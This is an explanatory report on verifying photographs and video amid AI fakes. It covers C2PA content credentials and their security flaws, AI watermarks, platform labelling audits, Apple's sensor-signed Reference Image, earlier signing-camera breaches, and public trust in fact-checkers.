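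The better answer to the numbers is that nobody has to check every clip. Imogen Piper of the Washington Post told CJR that investigators should not be debunking every viral AI video, and that working with reporters on the ground has become much more valuable. A newsroom that considers only clips whose makers it can find and question may return to roughly one fake for every real clip, and at that ratio the imagined body's 5% error rate is tolerable. Forensic Architecture, a research agency that reconstructs events from footage, similarly now interviews many more witnesses. A newsroom that works this way will pass over genuine clips from anonymous people, who often have the most to fear.

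Investigators can also move faster. Bellingcat's founder, Eliot Higgins, says his team published its findings on the Minneapolis shootings as it made them, because it expected the government to make false statements and wanted to publish first.

Genuine footage can mislead trusted people too. After the explosion at Gaza's Al-Ahli hospital in October 2023, newsrooms studied much the same clips and reached contradictory conclusions, and several had to correct their work. Browne says that copies with altered frame rates could hide a detonation, so investigators needed the original files. People who hold this view can fairly say that careful people were needed before AI fakes arrived, but they have to accept that careful people sometimes disagree, and that readers who see this may stop listening to them.

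Sanctions are the hardest part of Habgood-Coote's account to extend to governments. Reuters could drop Hajj for copying smoke in a photograph, but no editor could drop the federal officials who used AI to alter a photograph of a woman's arrest in Minneapolis so that she seemed to be crying. When the government later released a photograph of the gun it said it had recovered from Pretti, Star Tribune journalists had to ask whether the picture was real.

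## The view that authenticity can be proved with signed files

A signed record attached to the government's photograph of the gun could have shown the Star Tribune's journalists which device took it and any changes made to the file since. People who hold this view would spend less effort on spotting fakes and instead attach proof of origin to genuine files. Hyperdimensional's *Deepfakes and the Art of the Possible* describes the hoped-for result, in which AI pictures would keep circulating but viewers could usually tell them from camera pictures, and in time would assume that anything unverified was AI-made.

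Better generators do not defeat this approach. A forger with a perfect image model still cannot produce a news agency's digital signature without the agency's private key. The New York politician Alex Bores has called deepfakes "a solvable problem" and compared signed media to HTTPS, the encrypted web connection without which nobody would now trust a bank's website. flyingpenguin's *Cryptographic Provenance of C2PA Ain’t Gonna Stop Deepfakes* replies that the analogy undermines his case. A browser connecting to a bank can refuse an impostor because it has the address of the site it is supposed to reach, but a reader who comes across a photograph on social media has no particular signer to expect. HTTPS also confirms only who runs a website, and many fraudsters run encrypted sites.

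### Inside a signed record

The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which grew out of projects at Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. Google, Meta and Amazon also take part. The coalition's provenance records, publicly called Content Credentials, describe where a file came from and what was done to it.

Suppose a news agency's photographer takes a picture of a burning bus at a protest with a camera that supports the standard. The camera's software creates a record called a manifest, which contains assertions, a claim and a signature. Assertions are statements about the file. One might give the camera model and the time, another might state that a camera captured the scene, and one holds a hash of the image data. The claim lists a hash of each assertion, and the camera signs the claim with its private key.

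Because of this nesting, one signature protects all the assertions. If someone changes the colour of the bus in the image, the image no longer matches the hash in the assertion. If they replace that hash to cover the change, the assertion no longer matches the claim, and if they alter the claim, the signature check fails.

Readers also need to know whose signature it is. The manifest therefore includes a certificate, in which a certification authority states that the public key belongs to, say, the camera's maker. In its explainer on Content Credentials, C2PA (2025) calls a record valid if the hashes and signature match, and trusted only if the certificate also leads back to an authority on the coalition's trust list. Anyone can set themselves up as an authority and issue a certificate in any name, so a valid record may come from an impostor.

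At the agency, an editor crops and brightens the picture in software that also supports the standard. The software adds a second manifest, which lists these edits and refers to the first by its hash. The newspaper may add a third when it publishes the picture. The file carries all the manifests, and the latest is called the active manifest, according to Infosys, an IT consultancy. When a reader clicks the Content Credentials icon, software recomputes the image's hash, compares the assertions with the claim, checks the signature and looks up the certificate. The reader then sees a summary with the signer's name and the listed edits.

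The system does not yet cover every kind of news material. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, which signs photographs as the camera takes them, did not support video as of December 2026. EBU (2025), a report for European broadcasters, lists limited support for live streaming among the obstacles in newsrooms.

### What the record leaves out

If the caption reads "Protesters burn a city bus", the record shows only that a particular camera took the picture and that an editor cropped and brightened it, not who set the bus on fire. The bus may have caught fire in a crash. The crop may have removed a man in uniform holding a petrol can, and a reader could discover this only if the record kept a thumbnail of the original.

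Supporters accept this. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a report from Microsoft, which helped found the coalition, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) write that validated provenance data "is not proof that the content is true". A record can also be incomplete. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that checking a signature cannot reveal an event nobody recorded, such as a picture passing through software that writes no record before someone signs it.

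Signed files are least useful as proof of authenticity when the signer is also the forger. The British government has begun a trial of Content Credentials on some of its output, according to Government Communications' *Content Credentials*, which should help citizens who receive a forged ministerial announcement. The same system would not have helped people who saw the Minneapolis arrest photograph that federal officials altered. An unbroken chain of records would have exposed the alteration, but the officials controlled the file and could have deleted the earlier records and signed the altered picture again. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) lists such re-signing among the known attacks on the standard. The new signature would at least have tied the picture to the federal government, which could not then have blamed someone else.

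### Marks hidden in AI output

Signed records can help show that a file is genuine, while watermarks are hidden signals that AI generators place in their output so that software can recognise it as synthetic. The Office of Research Integrity's *Forensic Tools for Content Provenance* explains that Google DeepMind's version, SynthID, changes the pixels of generated images and the waveforms of generated audio. People do not notice the changes, but a matching detector can often find them even after someone has edited the file.

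A screenshot removes a C2PA record but may leave a watermark in place. The watermark holds much less information, often only an identification number. Young and colleagues therefore recommend using both, so that the number in a surviving watermark lets people find a full signed record stored elsewhere. They also considered fingerprints, compact descriptions of how a picture looks that software can search in a database to find near copies. They judged fingerprints too unreliable for verdicts shown to the public, but useful to investigators who can examine a match by hand.

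Watermarks work only when the makers of generators cooperate. A forger can choose a downloadable model that adds no mark, or alter the file until the mark disappears. RAND's *The Case for and Against AI Watermarking* (2024) warned that enthusiasm for watermarks was obscuring practical problems that had already limited their use for managing copyright and tracking files. Forgers can also test copies on public watermark detectors before releasing them, as they can with commercial fake detectors. Young and colleagues want extra safeguards before companies open their detectors to everyone. California already requires covered AI companies to offer a free public detection tool, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026).

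Young and colleagues also describe "reversal" attacks, which make genuine material look synthetic or synthetic material look genuine. Someone who wanted to discredit a real photograph could use an AI tool to change an unimportant corner of it and post the result. A platform would then accurately label the picture as modified with AI, and many viewers would take it for a fake. This would strengthen the liar's dividend, because liars could point to an official label. Young and colleagues suggest that checking tools should show where a picture was edited, so that viewers can see that the important part is unchanged.

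*Authenticated Contradictions* shows that a file can carry a valid signed record that conflicts with an AI watermark in the same file. Each passes its own test because the software that checks one does not check the other. An institution that checked both would notice the conflict and have a specific reason to investigate.

### Files with no record

Few files carry a record by the time a reader sees them. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry, runs a service that checks images on websites for C2PA records. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports that the service had found 15 records in 6,845 images (0.22%) by 1 July 2026, up from four records in mid-May.

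Those 15 records are weak evidence that the standard is proving news photographs genuine. OpenAI had signed six of them, IPTC itself four, Adobe three and the design company Canva two. No camera maker or newspaper had signed any, although a file signed by Adobe's software could contain an earlier record from a camera. One image had changed after signing, and another's certificate had expired.

Suppose an observer thinks a picture is equally likely to be genuine or fake, and forgers never attach a record. If 0.22% of genuine pictures carry one, its absence lowers the observer's belief that the picture is genuine from 50% to 49.9%. If half of genuine pictures carried records, belief would fall to 33%, and if 90% did, to 9%. A missing record is therefore weak evidence of forgery until most genuine files have one. Similarly, Google's Chrome browser began to mark all unencrypted pages "not secure"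 in 2018, when most of the pages its users loaded were already encrypted.

Viewers may become suspicious much sooner than that. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* warns that the absence of a record can lower trust. Hyperdimensional expects that viewers will assume anything unverified is AI-made. Even if 90% of genuine pictures had records, that rule would wrongly label one genuine picture in ten as AI-made. Many of these would come from people who had old phones or had removed the record for their own safety.

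C2PA acknowledges that its design does not protect against someone removing a record completely. Records also disappear by accident. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file to a website strip them. The photograph of the burning bus could therefore have three valid manifests when it leaves the newspaper but reach most of its audience without any.

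Platforms also differ in which marks they read. In March 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tested how platforms label AI content. IPTC reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled all the images and video from OpenAI's models. Instagram recognised some images from Meta's own generator, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Pinterest read OpenAI's C2PA records but missed Google's, which used more complex assertions. Meta recorded that its images were AI-generated in ordinary photo metadata, which some platforms don't check. IPTC's managing director, Brendan Quinn, said that platforms could adopt C2PA tomorrow and "simply need the will to prioritize it".

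Another audit, by Rijsbosch and colleagues, covered Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) reports that the platforms labelled only 61% of test uploads that carried standard AI marks, and commonly removed the marks after upload. Of the deepfakes that experts had identified in high-risk contexts, 33% had a platform label. If platforms label a third of deepfakes and no genuine material, the lack of a label has a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 in favour of the picture being genuine, about the same as the 1.6 for a volunteer's opinion that a muted video looks real.

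Tools for checking credentials can do little when few pictures carry them. PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025) tested a browser extension that displayed Content Credentials and found it "mostly useless", because so few of the pictures its reviewers came across had any. Camera makers had begun supporting the C2PA standard three years earlier.

### Weaknesses in the standard

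Wider adoption would bring only limited benefit if people could tamper with the records. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) is the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. A team from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, worked with a researcher at the US National Security Agency to examine the specification, the programme that certifies products, and several validators, the programs that check records. They found no fault with the underlying cryptography, but concluded that the rules for using it meet none of the goals they tested.

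| Goal | Who set it | What it requires | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim integrity | The coalition | Validators detect tampering with the record | Validators may accept signatures made with a stolen key |
| Weak file integrity | The coalition | Validators detect changes to the protected parts of the file | A thief with the key can sign an altered file |
| Timestamp agreement | The researchers | Signer and validator agree on when the file was signed | Someone can replace the timestamp unnoticed |
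| Validator consistency | The researchers | Approved validators reach the same verdict | Validators contradict one another |
| Strong file integrity | The researchers | Validators detect any change to the file | Some data, such as location, can lie outside the protection |

The failures with stolen keys come from a decision about privacy. When a key is compromised, the issuer can revoke its certificate, but the specification does not require validators to check. It allows them to check only by asking the issuer about that particular certificate, which can reveal what someone is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that a downloadable list of all revoked certificates, which the specification forbids, would protect privacy better and catch the forgeries.

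Adam Horshack used a Nikon camera to sign an AI image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. More than six months later, Adobe's validator still reported the signature as valid and another validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid, but neither showed the revocation. A newspaper relying on one validator and a lawyer relying on the other could both claim to have followed the standard.

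The timestamp failure follows from the order in which the parties sign. After the camera signs the claim, an independent service stamps the signature with the time. The stamp refers to the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the stamp, so someone can remove it and attach another. Golaszewski and colleagues found this through formal analysis, which models the protocol mathematically and searches for ways an attacker could make the parties disagree. An honest service stamps only the current time, so the replacement would usually make an old picture look newly signed. This would help someone pass off footage from a previous war as current.

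The location in a signed photograph may also be unreliable. Google's Pixel 10 Pro stores its GPS position in a part of the file that the signature does not cover, so that users can delete it later for privacy. The researchers changed the position in one such picture, and a certified validator displayed the false position without a warning. A fact-checker who used a valid record to confirm the place named in a caption could therefore be misled.

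Courts and inquiries may also have to check records years after an event. The Saville Inquiry reported 38 years after the shootings in Derry, and US federal law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. In a pilot programme, Arizona's Secretary of State signed an image that passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed.

Certification doesn't catch these problems, because it relies largely on what companies report about their own products, and no one examines the source code. Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. The coalition does not appear to have published a rebuttal. Version 2.3 of its specification, released in January 2026, and the Pixel 10 Pro include some of the researchers' suggestions, but version 2.4, released in April, addresses none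 of their concerns.

Neal Krawetz, the second author, had criticised the standard for years before the analysis, but anyone with a validator can repeat most of the demonstrations. The National Security Agency has been more favourable to the standard than its researcher's paper. In guidance published by the US Department of Defense in January 2025, the agency and its foreign partners encouraged organisations to begin preparing for Content Credentials. Organisations could act on both the guidance and the paper by preparing now and waiting to rely on the records. Most of the flaws look repairable, since the coalition could require revocation checks and tie the timestamp to the signature.

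### What viewers make of labels

Even a perfect record helps only if viewers draw the right conclusion from it. LeeYouk reviews several experiments on labels for AI content. Wittenberg and colleagues compared labels that describe how someone made a post with labels that warn it may mislead. Both kinds of label reduced belief in misleading posts. Labels about AI origin alone barely changed people's intention to engage with a post, and the warnings were better suited to discouraging people from sharing misinformation.

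Höltervennhoff and colleagues found a side effect that is more worrying for institutions. Labelling AI-generated images made participants less likely to believe false claims attached to those images. But it also made them more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images, and more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled AI images. Participants were using a label about the picture's origin to judge the claim beside it. When viewers rely on labels this way, a genuine photograph with a false caption becomes more persuasive, and forgers can produce one without any AI.

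More detail does not solve the problem. In another experiment in LeeYouk's review, readers said they preferred detailed notes on how a newsroom had used AI, but these notes lowered their trust and subscriptions, even as they led readers to check sources more. Schilke and Reimann found in 13 experiments that people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, even when disclosure was compulsory. A newsroom that discloses its use of AI may therefore lose trust to a competitor that does not, which gives editors a reason to let records disappear.

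LeeYouk tested a fuller form of disclosure with 15 people who made posts and 15 who viewed them, using AI images about the conflict between the United States and Iran. Viewers could see the techniques used, the purpose, the altered regions and each creator's history of disclosures. They used this information to judge who was trustworthy, but approving of a disclosure did not always lead them to trust what the picture showed. This is the right way to use a provenance record, although the 15 viewers knew they were in a study and may have paid more attention than people scrolling through a feed. These experiments also tested labels on AI content, so they are only indirect evidence of how people would treat a label saying that a camera took a picture.

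Signing everything could also expose the people who sign. Paquin (2025), in *Where are you from*, warns that it could endanger journalists and their sources, and suggests zero-knowledge proofs, which can mathematically prove something about a signer without revealing who it is. C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions* acknowledges that some governments suppress dissent with laws requiring journalists to register their identity, but says C2PA records are optional and need no sensitive information. The World Privacy Forum objects that, in practice, others can override a person's choice to opt out or remove details. Laws now make some marking compulsory. Kovalchuk (2026), in *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, explains that since 2 August 2026 the EU has required AI companies to mark synthetic output in machine-readable form and deployers to disclose certain deepfakes.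 Generators already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks, according to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. California has required hidden marks in AI images, video and audio since 2 August. Digital Policy Alert's *California AI Transparency Act including design requirements for large online platforms* reports that large platforms there must detect and disclose provenance data from 1 January 2027. From 2028 the state will also require makers of cameras and other recording devices to embed such data by default, according to AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*.

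## Cameras that sign a photograph at capture

California's rule for cameras will make provenance records more common, but a record is only as reliable as the software that writes it. Someone who controls that software can give it a generated picture of a burning bus and get a valid record naming a real camera. Attested capture tries to prevent this by having the camera itself sign a statement, when it takes the picture, that its sensor recorded the data.

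### Between the sensor and the signature

Software turns a camera sensor's raw measurements into a photograph. Each pixel records only one colour, so the software fills in the others. It also corrects for the lens, adjusts the brightness and compresses the result into a JPEG. On a phone, these steps run inside a large operating system. Most signing cameras add their signature after the last step.

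Apple (2026) names two ways to cheat such a camera. An attacker can feed false pixels into the connection that carries data from the sensor, so that every later step processes a picture the sensor never took, or take over the operating system and replace the image just before signing. Either way the signature is genuine, so checking it doesn't reveal the forgery. The attacker may also own the phone and can work on it for as long as necessary.

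Signing the raw values as they leave the sensor would defeat both attacks. Whoever turns those values into a viewable photograph could still change them, so Apple's solution is to sign twice.

### How Apple Reference Image works

Apple introduced Reference Image in September 2026 on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. When a photographer chooses Reference mode, the phone restarts its main camera's sensor in a special state. The sensor signs the pixels immediately after capture, and its own firmware cannot modify them. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, explains that each sensor creates its own private key on the factory line and never releases it. Apple certifies only the matching public key. Sam Gregory works for WITNESS, which helps people use video to defend human rights, and Apple briefed him before the launch.

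The phone's security chip separately signs values that come from outside the sensor, such as the digital zoom. A factory record ties the chip and the sensor to the same phone.

The phone also has to establish when it took the picture, but its own clock is easy to change. It therefore asks Apple for a cryptographic timestamp, every 15 minutes on average across the world, and keeps the latest one. The sensor signs this timestamp together with the pixels, which shows that the picture is no older than the timestamp, much as a newspaper does in a photograph of a hostage. After the capture, the phone requests another timestamp, which sets the latest time the picture could have been taken. Because the earlier timestamp is part of the signed data, nobody can swap it as Golaszewski's team swapped the timestamps on C2PA records.

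The width of this window depends on the network, because an offline phone can collect the later timestamp when it reconnects. A picture taken during a three-day internet shutdown might therefore have a window of three days. That would not have been precise enough to separate the morning strike on the school in Minab from the afternoon one, which Bellingcat did using shadows. A photographer can widen the window by staying offline, but cannot make the picture appear to have been taken outside it.

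Apple calls the signed bundle a "secure digital negative". Factree's *Apple Reference Image* (2026), a guide for the public from the fact-checker Fact Crescendo, also compares it to a film negative, which a photographer could show if anyone questioned the print.

A photographer who wants to use the negative asks Apple to develop it. The phone sends it to Private Cloud Compute, servers that Apple designed so that nobody, including its own staff, can see the data they process. According to TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026), the servers check both signatures and confirm that the sensor and security chip belong to the same phone and that approved software handled the image. They then produce and sign a JPEG. Tsai (2026), in *iPhone 18 Pro and iPhone 18 Pro Max*, could not see why a picture has to leave the phone. Apple's reason is that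 a hacked phone could alter the picture while developing it.

The final signature combines a widely used algorithm with one designed to resist quantum computers, and Apple hopes it will remain verifiable for decades. An inquiry held as long after the event as Saville's would need signatures that could still be verified.

The photographer gets an ordinary photograph, which can be edited freely, and a reference image that shows what the sensor recorded. Anyone who has both can compare them. The phone deletes the negative after 30 days unless the photographer saves it. Someone who expects a court case has a reason to save it, because the reference image carries only Apple's signature, while the negative still has the sensor's.

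### Withdrawing a photograph

Apple assumes that some fakes will get through. Its servers give each image a confidence score, based on whether the raw data has the physical characteristics expected of Apple's sensors. If the company finds fraud, it can revoke one image, or every image from one sensor, without looking at what the images show. According to Gregory, an AI model assigns the scores, and Apple keeps how the model works private because forgers could use that information.

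Secrecy is sensible here, but it gives Apple a power over other people's photographs that no newspaper or court has. If a photographer's sensor drifts out of the expected range, the reference images from their whole career could lose their standing, with no way for the photographer to examine why. Apple has not shown how often its model would make this mistake. Revocation also helps only if viewers' software checks for it, and Adobe's validator failed to do so for Nikon's revoked certificate.

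### How anonymous the photographer is

Every reference image carries the same Apple signature, so a viewer cannot tell which phone took it or whether two pictures came from the same phone. This answers the worry that signing could expose journalists and activists, which WITNESS examines in *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*.

Photographers are less anonymous to Apple itself. Husain and Nguyen (2026) point out in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* that, under Apple's privacy notice, the company receives sensor identifiers and some photo metadata through its servers. Apple may also keep photo IDs or device information as business records after a user switches the feature off. The notice does not state that Apple keeps the pictures.

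The servers have to decrypt the raw pixels to develop them. Before sending anything, a phone checks that the server is running software on Apple's public list of approved releases. Husain and Nguyen tested whether this check also shows what the software does with a picture, using two small servers they built to imitate the system. The check correctly identified the approved software on both, and both returned identical JPEGs for 27 photographs. But one server secretly kept about 48 kilobytes of data on each picture, enough to rebuild a reduced version, 64 pixels square, almost perfectly, and the check did not detect this.

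This does not show that Apple keeps anything. To do the same, Apple would have to approve dishonest software and publish it where researchers could inspect it. Inspection has limits, though. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, reverse-engineered the part of the system that runs on Apple's devices. Husain and Nguyen say they found no way to confirm that the source code Apple publishes matches the programs it ships. Since June 2026 Apple has also planned to run Private Cloud Compute on Google's servers, so users would have to trust more companies.

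A photograph's pixels may identify the phone that took it even if the signature does not. Manufacturing differences give every sensor its own noise pattern, and *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?* (2026) presents evidence that the pattern survives the heavy processing in modern phones. Police who seized a phone could take test pictures with it and look for the same pattern in a published reference image. Nobody appears to have tried this on reference images, but Apple processes them less than ordinary photographs, which should preserve more of the pattern.

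### Google's phones and professional cameras

The camera app on Google's Pixel 10, released in 2025, automatically attaches a C2PA record to every photograph. The signing keys stay in a security chip, and the phone uses each key for only one picture so that viewers can't link pictures to one another. But the phone signs each picture after processing it, so viewers have to trust the processing software.

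Professional cameras also sign after processing. According to PetaPixel, Leica and Nikon first supported C2PA in 2022, and Sony and Fujifilm in 2024. A camera runs far less outside software than a phone, so there are fewer ways to attack it. Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones, by contrast, added a record only when someone edited a photograph with AI, so untouched photographs had no record.

| System | When it signs | Pictures covered | Signature the viewer sees |
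|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Reference Image | In the sensor, then again on Apple's servers | Those taken in an optional mode with the main camera | Apple's, the same on every image |
| Google Pixel 10 | On the phone, after processing | All those taken with Google's camera app | From a key used only once |
| Professional C2PA cameras | In the camera, after processing | Those taken with signing switched on | The camera's, certified by its maker |
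| ProofMode, an independent app | On the phone, after the app receives the picture | Those the user chooses to sign | The user's own |

Apple's design gives the strongest assurance for a single photograph, so a court examining one disputed picture would prefer it. Google's covers far more photographs and would be more useful to a newsroom sorting through thousands of uploads, because few people who witness a crime will have switched on a special mode first.

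### Signing cameras that failed

Canon sold a system in the 2000s that let police and insurers check whether a photograph was original. In November 2010 Dmitry Sklyarov, of the Russian software company ElcomSoft, showed that he could extract the secret key from a camera's memory and use it to sign any picture. Canon's checker accepted his fake photograph of an astronaut planting a Soviet flag on the moon. Some models used the same key in every camera, so extracting it from one compromised all cameras of that model. Sklyarov concluded that Canon could not fix the cameras already sold, because they had nowhere safe to keep a key. He recommended a separate secure chip in future models.

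Five months later ElcomSoft announced that it had done the same to Nikon's system. Nikon used proper digital signatures, but its cameras also failed to protect the private key. Neither company is known to have repaired the cameras already in use. Courts and insurers had relied on both systems for years, and would have had no warning if a criminal had found the faults first.

Nikon's next system also failed, although its signing key stayed secret. In September 2025, shortly after the company added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera, the photographer Adam Horshack got the camera to sign his AI image of a pug flying an aeroplane. A feature for combining exposures let it sign a picture containing material it had not captured. Nikon suspended the service that issued certificates and later revoked those it had issued, including those on genuine photographs.

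Apple's design addresses both kinds of failure. Each sensor has its own key, so a thief who extracted one could forge pictures from only that phone, until Apple noticed and revoked them. In Reference mode the sensor cannot combine or alter images. However, Apple alone now signs every finished picture, so a breach of its servers would be much worse than a breach of one camera. The Canon and Nikon faults came to light because outsiders took cameras apart and published what they found. By early December 2026, outsiders had had the iPhone 18 Pro for less than three months, so the lack of a published break is not yet strong evidence that the design is secure.

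### Photographing a screen

A valid reference image establishes that a particular kind of sensor recorded this pattern of light within a stated period, but not why the light was there. An iPhone pointed at one of William Mumler's ghost portraits would produce a valid reference image, but that wouldn't show that the ghost was real. *The Birthmark Standard* (2026), a rival design for signing cameras, states that staged photographs pass its checks.

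Screen recapture, which means photographing a displayed or printed fake with a genuine camera, requires none of the people or money needed to stage a riot. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised the problem as soon as Apple published its design. Gregory notes that Apple does not say in its technical description whether its fraud model looks for recapture. A test of whether the data came from an Apple sensor would not catch recapture, because the data does come from one.

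Suppose the evidence in the bribe case is a photograph that, like the clip once fakes were easy to make, appears with probability 0.4 if the minister is guilty and 0.2 if not. If one genuine photographer in ten has a signing phone, and one forger in ten uses one to photograph a fake on a screen, a signed picture appears with probability 0.04 if the minister is guilty and 0.02 if not. The likelihood ratio is still 2, so the signature adds nothing. If half of forgers do this, the ratio falls to 0.4, and a signed picture should lower belief in the bribe from 50% to 29%.

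Adding a check that stops 95% of photographed screens and passes 98% of real scenes raises the ratio to 39, with one in ten on each side. That is almost the 40 that a clip had before fakes became easy to make. In this example, the signature alone would not help the observer, but it forces the forger to use a real camera, where the check can detect a photographed screen.

Sony's cameras measure depth when they take a picture, so a newsroom can check whether the subject was three-dimensional rather than a flat image. This works well for a minister across a table but less well for smoke on the horizon, where there is little depth to measure. Capture apps have long used software to look for traces of a screen, such as the interference patterns that appear when a camera photographs a screen's grid of pixels. Forgers can respond by using better displays or good prints.

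Signed camera settings may also help reveal that a picture was taken of a screen. A street at midday is many times brighter than an ordinary monitor, so an exposure that suits a dim room would be hard to explain in a picture of the street, though the forger could choose a night scene instead. Forgers also have to recapture pictures one at a time, and one discovered fake could discredit every picture from that phone. Recapture is therefore better suited to faking a single decisive photograph than to flooding the internet. Even then, investigators can ask where the photographer was standing.

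### Lamps that mark the scene

Signing cameras don't protect people who are filmed with ordinary phones. In 2025 Peter Michael, Abe Davis and colleagues at Cornell University described a way to protect an event through its lighting. A small controller makes the lamps in a hall flicker very slightly in a pattern that looks random but follows a secret code. People don't notice the flicker, but any camera in the room records it.

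Someone who knows the code can then extract a faint second version of the video, which shows the time and the scene as that lamp alone would have lit it. If a forger removes ten seconds of the speech, the times jump. If the forger pastes in another person, that area looks wrong in the extracted version because it doesn't respond to the code. Video that an AI model generates from scratch contains no coherent code. The team could make forgery harder by using several lamps with different codes in one scene, because the fake would have to agree with all of them.

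The method needs an organiser who controls the lights, so it suits press conferences, debates and interviews but would not have helped in Minneapolis. It also depends on the organiser's honesty. A minister who said something embarrassing under coded lamps could refuse to release the code, or claim that the genuine video fails the test. Organisers could prevent this by giving the code to a court or a group of rival newsrooms before the event.

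### People without such a camera

The cheapest phone with Reference Image costs $1,199 in the United States, according to the Apple announcement that Tsai quotes. Apple noted that the feature was unavailable in China at launch because of regulatory requirements. iPhone 18 Pro owners in the EU could view reference images but not take them. WITNESS's *Ticks or it didn’t happen* (2019), a study of tools for trusted capture, listed who such systems might exclude as its first dilemma.

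The American Civil Liberties Union asks whether someone in a poor neighbourhood who films abuses by the authorities will find the video "dismissed as untrusted". The danger is greatest for the people Rini had in mind, whose word the public already discounts. Signed pictures could increase that danger if officials have phones that sign photographs and the people they arrest do not. A police department could offer a signed photograph of a weapon on the ground, staged or not, against an unsigned video showing how the weapon got there.

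Independent tools reduce this dependence on a few companies. About fifteen years ago, WITNESS and the Guardian Project, a group of developers, began building what became ProofMode because officials kept dismissing real footage from places like Syria. They also tried to persuade phone makers to build in an "eyewitness mode", and talked to Apple about it in 2016 and 2017. ProofMode runs on ordinary phones. It hashes each picture, gathers supporting data such as the time and, if the user allows it, the location, and signs everything with the user's key. An outside service can also add a timestamp.

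The app receives a picture only after the phone has processed it, so it cannot detect false pixels from a hacked phone. Its proof is weaker than Apple's, but it is free and no company can switch it off for a whole country. Users also choose what to reveal, although reusing a signing key can link their pictures.

Newer proposals still depend partly on phone makers. *A-Tag* (2026) requires a live person to be present when a file is signed, but on iPhones it keeps its keys in Apple's security chip. It can also print a QR code on the picture so that people can find the record after a website strips the metadata. *The Birthmark Standard* would replace the single company with a consortium that keeps a shared public register. Manufacturers would confirm that a camera is genuine, knowing only that it belongs to a group of about 1,000. Its developers have tested a prototype on a small hobbyist computer,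 and no manufacturer appears to have adopted it.

Companies have been slow to adopt C2PA on their own. PetaPixel asked every camera maker about it and found them waiting for newspapers to adopt it, while the newspapers waited for the cameras. California's 2028 rule, which appears to be the only law on the matter, may break the deadlock. It covers cameras and phones first produced for sale in the state from that year, and they must embed data that includes the maker's name, the device and the time of capture. The duty applies only as far as it is technically feasible and fits widely adopted standards. The rule does not require the sensor to sign anything, so a phone that writes the record in software would comply. The EU's marking rules do not cover ordinary cameras.

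## Trust in fact-checkers and the case for correction by crowds

Most disputed pictures will carry no signature for years to come, so somebody still has to judge them. Online, fact-checkers do much of that work. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects in 116 countries for Duke University's Reporters' Lab, up from about 180 at the end of 2016. About 180 organisations have signed the code of the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which requires them to disclose their funding and document each check well enough for others to repeat it.

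Fact-checkers have no bailiffs, so unless a platform acts on a verdict, it settles a dispute only if readers accept it.

### Who trusts fact-checkers

Few surveys ask about fact-checkers by name. Political Wire's *Most Republicans Say Fact Checkers Are Biased* (2019) reports a Pew survey in which 70% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats said that fact-checkers tend to favour one side. Responses were more favourable in January 2025, when pollsters asked 1,003 US adults a more practical question: whether it was acceptable for platforms to rely on independent fact-checkers to verify posts about public health. Boston University's *Across parties, Americans accept removal of false health info* (2025) reports that 63% said yes, including 73% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans.

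AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll from August 2026, provides the newest American figures on trust in authorities in general. In it, 60% of people said data would make them very likely to consider something factual, and 49% said the same of verification by scientists, but only 19% said so of verification by federal agencies and 17% of verification by the media. The figure for having seen a photograph or video was 29%, so Americans still put more weight on pictures than on the federal agencies and media that might vouch for them. Among Republicans, 45% said media reporting is rarely or never based on facts, compared with 18% of Democrats.

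Americans trust government agencies more when their own party holds the presidency. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Democrats who at least moderately trusted federal agencies for information about the government fell from 72% to 41%, while the share of Republicans who did rose from 26% to 49%.

Trust in news across 48 countries and territories has fallen to its lowest level since measurement began in 2015, according to the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*. Press Gazette gives the figure as 37%. In an earlier edition's survey, reported in *How the public checks information it thinks might be wrong*, people asked where they would check a suspicious story most often named news outlets they trusted, official sources and search engines. Many also named fact-checking sites, although few people visit these routinely, and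 people on the political right were less likely to do so. About half of people in Denmark, Finland and Sweden would turn to a news source, but fewer would in France, Italy and Spain.

### Meta's withdrawal

From 2016, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, paid outside organisations to check posts and put warnings on those they rated false. On 7 January 2025 it announced it would end this programme in the United States and let users write and rate corrections instead. In *Community Notes*, Meta says it does not think it should be an arbiter of truth.

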